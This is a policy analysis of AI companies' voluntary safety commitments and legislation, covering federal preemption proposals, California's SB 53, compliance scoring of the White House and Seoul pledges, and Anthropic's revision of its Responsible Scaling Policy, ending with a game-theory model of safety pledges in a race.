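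OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress adopts rules that the states have already tried. Congress would start from the California, New York and Illinois laws and require annual independent audits of large developers. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it couldn't block a release, and developers could release their models if it missed its deadline. Federal law would then override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI argues that these risks are national or international, that companies need one predictable set of rules, and that no single company should decide how fast AI advances.

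In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows OpenAI's title, Khan (2026) identifies a problem with the order of these steps. Congress could override state laws immediately, but evaluators don't yet have agreed methods for measuring some of the most important risks, such as AI systems improving themselves. If the override came first, working state laws would stop applying before the federal system could replace them. Khan also notes that the proposed audit would test whether a company follows its own framework, so it would do little to fix a weak framework.

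Khan reports that eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic made a stricter one, which would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the details. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

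The controversy was about when the government could act. Under the draft bill, it could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) also reported. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must plan for and report on, but it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", not imminent. Officials could rarely prove that a biological attack was imminent before anyone had used the model.

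*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation. The draft would also override some state laws. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill contained proposals the company had openly promoted since June and called them "sensible policies". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the backlash from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise part of the bill.

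The leaked bill is better evidence for Campos's fear of weak legislation than for the claim that promises delay legislation. Anthropic was asking Congress for a law, not arguing that its voluntary policy made one unnecessary. But the bill would have given the government less power than the company's own June proposal seemed to offer.

### When a voluntary statement becomes enforceable

A promise can have legal force without a new AI law, because the FTC's power to sue companies for deception covers claims about a product's safety. In 2020 the agency accused the video-call company Zoom of claiming to offer end-to-end encryption when it held keys that could give it access to customers' meetings. No law required Zoom to offer that encryption, but once the company advertised it, the FTC could sue over the failure to provide it. Zoom settled and agreed to run a security programme with regular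 outside assessments.

The FTC has brought a case much like Habryka's privacy policy example. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, with promising not to share customers' information and then changing its policy to allow sharing, even of information it had already collected. A safety framework is harder to protect this way. Gateway's customers had handed over their information under the old promise, whereas an AI company that weakens its framework can say the new terms apply only to future models. Most of the people at risk from a frontier model may also never have read the framework or bought anything from the company.

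SB 53 avoids these difficulties by making the framework binding. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The developer can still withdraw promises or otherwise weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change. This partly answers Habryka, since the developer can no longer quietly ignore a promise.

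The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had pursued xAI over its missed deadline, tested this duty within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied this. According to *Fortune*, the company said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently over long periods. Before 2026, a dispute over the wording of a voluntary document would have had no consequences under California's AI law.

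The case also illustrates how enforcing promises that companies write themselves gives them a reason to make the wording vaguer. The penalty may be too small to change much else. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of any such company's yearly revenue. Minimum standards set by law would help more than a larger fine, because a company couldn't escape them by rewriting its policy.

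### How to tell codification from delay

Karnofsky's main reply to the critics is that lawmakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, so they find it much easier to require something companies already do. A commenter on Campos's essay added that adopting an imperfect policy early makes it easier to pass a better one later, because lawmakers will have many more chances to act as AI grows in importance. Campos doubted there would be time for this and asked for evidence that standards in any industry had ever risen substantially within five years.

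State laws have sometimes followed companies' voluntary practices. California required large developers to publish safety frameworks two years after Anthropic published its first, and Illinois added an audit requirement ten months later. But California's law, SB 53, also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and few AI companies had published a whistleblowing policy at the time. Whistleblower laws already existed in other industries, so legislators didn't need AI companies to show that they were practical. Early adoption probably matters most for practices specific to AI, such as capability thresholds, where legislators have no older law to copy.

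The next few laws should make it easier to judge whether voluntary practice mainly helps legislation or mainly delays or weakens it. If it helps, we would expect new laws to take up practices soon after companies adopt them and then add stronger requirements. If it delays or weakens legislation, we would expect lawmakers to cite promises when they reject bills, and federal law to override stricter state rules without matching them. Illinois's audit requirement is a good test, because a federal law could extend it to the whole country, as OpenAI proposes, or cancel it before the first audit in 2028. Six companies' promise to hire auditors by 31 December is another test, because members of Congress could use those contracts as proof that mandatory audits are practical or as a reason not to require them.

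## Whether companies keep their promises

AI companies have made safety promises to governments since July 2023, so the newest pledges can be judged against a record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) is the most thorough check, scoring all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments.

### Scoring the White House commitments

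The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. For instance, they split the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. For each company, they collected blog posts, research papers, system cards and policies that the company had published by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports. A company got a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met.

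Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team resolved any disagreements between them. The two researchers agreed 75.6% of the time, less often than the scorers of the 2025 transparency index. The index's designers wrote their indicators to be scored, but the White House text was often too vague to score easily.

| Score | Companies |
| --- | --- |
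| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average score was about 53%. The top six companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, but this doesn't show that membership improves conduct. They are also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write public documents, and some of the lower scorers barely build models of their own. Apple signed a year after the first group and had only five months before the cut-off.

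Scores varied even more between commitments. The averages below come from the longer version of the study, in which Wang and colleagues give and explain every score. Only the weight security figure comes from the published abstract.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks |
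| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Two showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 joined a government-run consortium, but two shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 35% | Two covered every risk the pledge listed |
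| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Nobody got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper also gives 23% for weight security. The difference comes from Palantir, which the paper lists in one place among the eleven companies that scored zero. In another place, it gives Palantir full marks by default because the company doesn't seem to develop frontier models.

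### One indicator, two companies

The White House asked companies to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". To get this point, a company had to show that it restricted access to the weights themselves, not just to data or code.

OpenAI got the point because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic didn't, because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned tools for managing access but didn't state that they covered the weights. However, Anthropic was the only company credited with an insider-risk programme, because its policy mentioned one.

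The study measures disclosed compliance, meaning how much of each promise a company has publicly shown it is keeping. Anthropic probably did limit which employees could copy its most valuable property, and OpenAI had probably given some thought to insiders. One more sentence in a public document could have changed either company's score.

### Errors in both directions

Companies may comply with their commitments more than they disclose. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a zero on the others doesn't prove a broken promise. Companies also have a good reason not to disclose security measures. Wang and colleagues respond that at least one company satisfied every indicator on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed something too. More companies disclosed such measures in the transparency index a year later, which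 suggests that some of the earlier zeros reflected a lack of disclosure more than a lack of security measures.

The scoring was also sometimes stricter than the pledge. Companies had promised to set up rewards for people who find flaws in their AI, or to include AI in the reward programmes they already ran. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate items, so a company that did only one got 50%. Under the pledge's wording either is enough, and by that standard half of the signatories kept this promise.

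But disclosed compliance can also be higher than real compliance, because the researchers took companies' documents at face value. Some points required no effort. Salesforce received all four points for marking audio and images because its main models produce neither. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 50% to 42%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also can't show that the pledge changed any company's behaviour. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but companies advertise that anyway.

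Reviewers can also disagree about the same programme. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Transformer's review one year after the pledge, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch said OpenAI's reward programme excluded issues with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment, citing a document from 2023. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, complied while excluding jailbreaks, because the promise was worded so loosely that a company could keep it without paying anyone to look for the most important flaws.

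### The Seoul deadline

The promise made in Seoul to publish a safety framework is easier to check. Twelve of the 20 eventual signatories have kept it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. IBM later topped the transparency index, so a company can be unusually open and still fail to keep a specific promise.

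The deadline for publishing was the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. By March, METR counted twelve frameworks, nine of them published since the Seoul summit, though xAI's was only a draft. The count was still twelve that December. The deadline seems to have worked on companies that were willing to meet it roughly on time, but the rest didn't catch up later.

The companies had promised more than publication, and the Midas Project (2025) graded the original 16 signatories on the whole promise nine days after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component, and it gave six companies an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes the same results as six companies in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six falling short. "Full compliance" overstates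 the results, since the best grade was Anthropic's B− and the Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company.

Other parts of the Seoul text are much harder to grade. Companies also promise to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory), but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's resources are sufficient.

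### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a system card. It called the release experimental, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model beforehand and that a report was coming. Google published a short card in mid-April. On 28 April it added that outside testers had been involved, but it didn't name them.

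That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), cites promises to test models before deploying them, with independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to disclose how governments are involved, if at all. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute, among others, had tested its models. But Google had given the institute this model only after releasing it.

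The lateness is hard to call a breach, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The silence about governments is easier to call one, since companies had promised to disclose that information. PauseAI makes a similar distinction in its background notes, accusing Google of violating the "spirit" of the testing promise but explicitly violating the disclosure promise. The British government, which had helped broker the pledge, reacted mildly. When asked in Parliament about Google's compliance, a minister replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

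xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results until a card came out in August. The gaps have continued with other products. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, reviewed the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. It found no card for xAI's Grok Imagine, and among the generators that did have cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety. The paper cautions that a missing document doesn't mean missing safeguards.

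OpenAI gave a different explanation in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. That may well have been true, but if a company can decide that a release is experimental or not at the frontier, it can also decide when its promise applies. A pledge could prevent this by requiring a system card on the day customers first get access, whatever the company calls the release.

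### Test results that don't support the conclusion

A company can publish a system card on time and still give readers little reason to believe its conclusion. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) examines how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used test results to argue that their models weren't too dangerous. It criticises the companies mainly for not explaining how the results led to that conclusion.

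OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. o3 did so well on one that the test was nearly too easy to be useful, and it matched or beat the human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 fell short of its threshold for dangerous biological capability, but didn't explain why or say what result would have led it to conclude otherwise. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic stated that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant.

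Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. If a tester withholds a useful tool or allows only one attempt, the model looks weaker than it would in the hands of a determined user. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it counted several attempts instead of one. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

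He acknowledges that he chose these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how often testing goes wrong. They also don't show that any of the models was dangerous. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous cyber capabilities, but Meta's tests weren't good enough to establish that. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report on similar grounds in May 2026.

Counting system cards therefore overstates progress. Stein-Perlman's easiest request to meet was that companies explain how they interpret each result and what would change their minds. A company that has already run the tests could do this in a few paragraphs. Testing more thoroughly and letting an outsider hold the company to the results would be harder.

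### Elections, the G7 and the record since

In February 2024, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, reviewed the accord in 2025. The companies hadn't agreed on a common measure of success or a schedule for reporting it, so an outside reviewer could list the steps they announced but couldn't tell how much deceptive content the companies had caught or missed.

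The G7 reporting framework uses a common questionnaire about whether companies follow the G7's code of conduct. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all answered it in the first round, so they kept a promise to report. But their answers were not checked, so they are weak evidence that the companies follow the code.

Nobody appears to have repeated Wang and colleagues' work with evidence from 2026. The closest thing is the Midas Project's running log of changes and violations. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concludes that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. One of its main cases is the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The log can't show what share of promises companies keep, because it doesn't record the ones they keep. Compliance is also becoming harder to measure because companies can't violate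 promises they have withdrawn, and several large developers had weakened their commitments by July 2026, according to Axios.

### Which promises companies keep

The table lists the Seoul framework alongside ten of the White House indicators and counts only what companies have shown publicly. It excludes the points Palantir received by default on model weight security. The entries for cost, visibility and wording are rough judgements.

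| Promise | Companies shown to keep it | Cost | Can outsiders see it? | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report what a model can do | 16 of 16 | Low | Yes | Clear |
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 of 16 | Low | Yes | Clear |
| Publish a safety framework | 12 of 20 | Fairly low | Yes | Clear about publishing, loose about content |
| Protect children | 11 of 16 | Varies | Partly | Very vague |
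| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 8 of 16 | Fairly low | Yes | Loose |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 of 16 | Moderate | Yes | Fairly clear |
| Limit access to weights | 3 of 16 | Moderate | No | Clear |
| Share risk information with government | 2 of 16 | Low | Rarely | Loose |
| Test for every listed risk | 2 of 16 | High | Only through reports | Clear |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 | Varies | No | Very vague |
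| Run an insider-threat programme | 1 of 16 | High | No | Clear |

Cost partly explains which promises companies keep. The promises that every company kept are cheap, and the expensive ones are among those kept least often. But sharing information with a government costs little compared with training a model, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they did it. Half of the companies had no reward programme that covered their AI, although such programmes are affordable and companies have good reason to publicise them.

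Visibility fits the pattern better. Where outsiders couldn't see whether companies kept a promise, at most three were shown to have kept it. This is partly due to the method, because Wang and colleagues could only count what they could see. The Seoul record doesn't have this problem, since everyone could see who had published a framework. Eight companies still missed that promise, which shows that visibility isn't enough. Most of them faced few consequences, so the reward r for keeping the promise was small.

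Vague wording doesn't predict whether a company gets credit. One sentence of the White House text covers both protecting children and empowering trust and safety teams, yet 11 companies got credit for the first and two for the second. The difference depended largely on what the scorers accepted as evidence. Vague wording matters more when someone tries to prove a breach, as in the disputes over OpenAI's reward programme and Google's late model card.

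The best predictor may be whether a company gains by showing that it has kept the promise. A description of a model's abilities helps to sell it, and a list of forbidden uses, which 15 of the 16 companies published, gives the company some protection when a customer misuses the model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found the same pattern in a sample of 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's design, computing needs and performance measures, while more than 80% had nothing on interpretability, or how people can understand why a model produces its answers. In terms of the adoption condition, companies reliably keep a promise when b alone is nearly as large as c, and most other promises need an outside reward that depends on proof of compliance.

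Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require proof that companies have kept them. Each pledge should state what evidence would count as proof and apply only to companies whose business it fits. Companies should also have to report, for example six months after signing, what they did and whether they would have done it without the pledge. Anthropic already has a web page listing its commitments beside the actions it has taken. The six signatories of the White House accord could each publish a similar page for their December and January deadlines.

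## Whether voluntary practices survive competition

Most of the promises that AI companies have kept required little sacrifice. A company could lose its lead by keeping a promise to stop building a more powerful model until it is safe. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind and dropped it in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced version 2.2.

### What the earlier policy promised

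Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "a public commitment" not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic broadened in October 2024. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces the new footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards. The other developer no longer had to be malicious or reckless. Anthropic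 said that if it lowered its safeguards, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

Anthropic could also change a standard before it applied. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that security had to stop. Anthropic explained, perhaps correctly, that the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't significantly affect the risks in question.

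### What version 3.0 changed

The table compares the two versions, drawing mainly on Williams and Freund's analysis.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No general promise to pause |
| Security against state-backed thieves | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
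| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must argue that it has made the risks acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Reports on overall risk | None | Every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Going ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks | Allowed under the escape clause | Needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

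The Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees Anthropic's mission. The company kept its anonymous channel for reporting violations and its yearly outside check on procedures, and it added a public roadmap and promises about matching competitors.

Both versions of Anthropic's policy let it take account of its rivals, but the default has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic would begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had none. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The default matters because a company can rarely see how well its rivals protect their models. When the evidence is unclear, the default applies, and it now favours continuing with weaker safeguards.

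### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is that one company's caution doesn't determine how much risk everyone faces. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a scenario in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards. In that case, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and help the public.

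The argument against pausing is strongest when rivals are close behind and wouldn't stop in response. It is weaker for a company with a long lead, which may be why Anthropic still promises to delay in that case. Anthropic gave up its broader promise because it expected competition to make pausing harmful, but it acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's other reasons concern both competition and the policy's design. Because the thresholds were ambiguous, Anthropic might have had to pause on evidence too weak to convince anyone else. Governments had acted slowly, which Anthropic blamed on politics shifting towards competitiveness and economic growth. The highest safeguards looked impossible for Anthropic to build alone. It could have defined them loosely enough to meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

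Ambiguous thresholds would be a problem even for a company with no competitors, but that company could wait for better tests. A company with competitors would fall behind while it waited.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that thresholds with severe consequences discourage honesty. If declaring a threshold met would force a company to pause, its staff have a strong reason to find that the model falls just short. It is easier to admit that a model has met a threshold with milder consequences, but the admission then does less to protect people.

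### The charge of a broken promise

Critics mostly accept that the old policy was unworkable but object to how Anthropic had presented it. Habryka, who had heard Anthropic employees describe the policy as binding, thinks the company was right to abandon it but should be held accountable for breaking a promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice, but argues that people had relied on the promise and that future promises will now be harder to trust.

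His best evidence is an exchange about the original policy. A critic complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the critic evidently hadn't read the document, and quoted Anthropic's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models if safety procedures fell behind. After the 2026 rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. That is a fair reading, since the critic's complaint was about clarity, but few people reading the exchange would have thought the pause was optional.

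Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety, dismiss critics and make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly conceded the first two points. He wrote that the early policy and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much firmer than they were, and that he was among those who had shown poor judgement. He disputed the third point, saying that the commitments were meant to make it easier to pass similar rules into law.

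This timing is a general weakness of promises to pause. In the terms of the adoption condition, a company receives the reward r, goodwill and easier recruitment, when it makes the promise, but incurs the cost c only if it later has to stop. By then it already has the staff and the reputation, and the cost has grown with its business. The main remaining incentive to keep the promise is the anger it would face for breaking it. Mowshowitz argues that such complaints are how people enforce firm commitments, and he thinks Karnofsky treats them as one more reason to avoid making any.

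Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They compare three options:

- Anthropic could have kept the promise and really paused, at the price of falling behind.
- It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to claim that its own models added little to the risk.
- It could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures, as it did.

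They prefer the last, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a commitment it won't follow. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They worry about this less than others do, partly because they never thought a pause was likely.

Their comparison is convincing for the options it covers, but it leaves out a conditional promise with named partners. Anthropic could have said which rivals would have to stop and on what terms it would stop with them. In June 2026 it moved some way towards this. Fortune (2026) reported that the company favoured a pause if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed "to stop under the same conditions". It also wanted a credible way to show that they had slowed, and cited treaties on nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific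 American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine. The offer named no partners, deadline or method of checking, so it committed Anthropic to nothing and can't settle whether he is right.

Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before releasing the most capable models. Neither would require rivals to act. They argue that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

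### Escape clauses at other companies

Other leading developers also retreated from promises to pause, as Williams and Freund had feared. But about a year before Anthropic's version 3.0, two of them, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had already made their promises depend on competitors' actions, so Anthropic's rewrite can't have started the trend.

When Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, it wrote that some safeguards would do society much less good if only some developers used them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated that April, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it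 doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's conditions are better than an unconditional right to withdraw, because outsiders would at least learn that the company had lowered its standards. The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could remove most of its safeguards and still be more protective than a rival with almost none. When several companies have clauses like this, the least careful developer can lower the standard that all of them feel bound to meet.

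By the spring of 2025, the three companies with the oldest safety frameworks had all reserved the right to do less if a rival did. Anthropic's broader clause came a few months before the other two, so the other companies may have followed its example here too. The similarity could also be due to the competition they all faced, or to METR's 2023 outline, which all three knew and which recommended an exception for reckless competitors.

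### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic revised its policy four more times by July 2026, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the newest on 2 December.

| Version | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| 3.1, 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated research, and adds that Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the trust request outside reviews, and requires its approval of the reviewers |
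| 3.3, 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, 8 July | Redefines the research threshold again, and requires Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted a public report |

Some of the changes strengthened Anthropic's governance and others weakened it. The trust gained a real power in April. In July, Anthropic stopped promising unredacted risk reports to all its regular-clearance staff and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, with lightly redacted copies for the rest. It cited the sensitivity of some information and its own growth. In the added sentence on pausing, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer, which describes an intention but doesn't commit the company to anything.

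The repeated edits to the research threshold are more worrying in principle, because Anthropic was approaching it at the time. Under the July version, the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Yet four months later Anthropic declared the threshold met, on the basis of future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold on its own, "though this assessment is uncertain".

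That declaration fits Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Under the earlier policy, the same finding would probably have required Anthropic either to protect against state-backed attackers or to pause, and the company might have resisted making it. But METR's review and the coming share sale also pushed the company to be candid, so the milder consequences don't fully explain the declaration.

Anthropic then slowed down a little. On 30 November it announced that, because of safety and security concerns, it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could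 grow. The policy doesn't seem to have required either step. Once Anthropic crosses the research threshold, the policy commits it to security research, closer monitoring and outside review, but requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards.

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic accepted a delay that it hadn't promised. This is evidence that a single company can slow down at least somewhat despite competition. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic would host outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only with the rest of the industry.

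The delay is short, however. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts it at six weeks or more, and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic has adopted 14. The company's voluntary wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he wants for everyone. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors evidently didn't treat a short delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading proves little. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, but six weeks is probably too short to count. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to Lotz, but that requires giving up much less than delaying a model of its own.

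### A model of safety pledges in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, 2022) uses a formal model to help explain when a pledge can withstand this pressure. In the model, developers race to be first to dominate a field with AI. Each developer works either safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is s times as fast, but carries a probability p of a disaster that wipes out that developer's gains. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers who finish together share it. Over time, developers copy those who do better.

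Suppose that unsafe work is twice as fast, the risk of disaster is 60%, and the prize is worth 10 per round to a developer who wins by working safely. The example leaves out income during the race and the direct cost of safety work to keep the arithmetic simple.

| The developer's choice | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 8 | 4 |

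Two safe developers split 10, so each gets 5. An unsafe developer racing against a safe one finishes in half the time and so earns 20 per round, but it has only a 40% chance of keeping this, which makes 8 on average. Two unsafe developers split the 20 and face the same risk, so each averages 4. Each developer does better by cutting corners, although both would prefer the 5 they get when both are safe to the 4 they get when both are unsafe. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the earlier two-company example, with speed as the reason to defect.

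The dilemma exists only when the risk p is between 1 − 1/s, which is 50% here, and 1 − 1/(3s), or about 83%. In that range, both developers gain from mutual safety, but safe work spreads without help only when p is higher still. When p is below 50%, the developers earn more if both race. Han and colleagues warn that punishing all unsafe work at these lower risks would suppress useful innovation, which is the over-regulation in their title.

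Their alternative is to let developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to work safely, and to punish only those who sign and then break it. Other developers or an institution would punish offenders by slowing them down. Han and colleagues find that this leads to good outcomes across the short races they study. In the example, developers sign when working safely brings them more than racing. Suppose the agreement takes effect only if both sign, and both race otherwise. Signing then brings each developer 5 instead of 4. At a risk of 30%, racing would bring each developer 7, so neither would sign and nobody would be punished.

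Whether developers keep to the agreement depends on how cheating is punished and how often it is caught. A developer that signs and then cheats gets a payoff of 8, instead of 5 for complying. To deter this, the punishment has to cut the cheater's speed from 2 to below 1.25. If some cheating goes unnoticed, more than three in eight cheats must be caught, even when the punishment takes away the entire payoff. With a weaker punishment or less detection, a developer can gain by signing to make the other slow down and then cheating.

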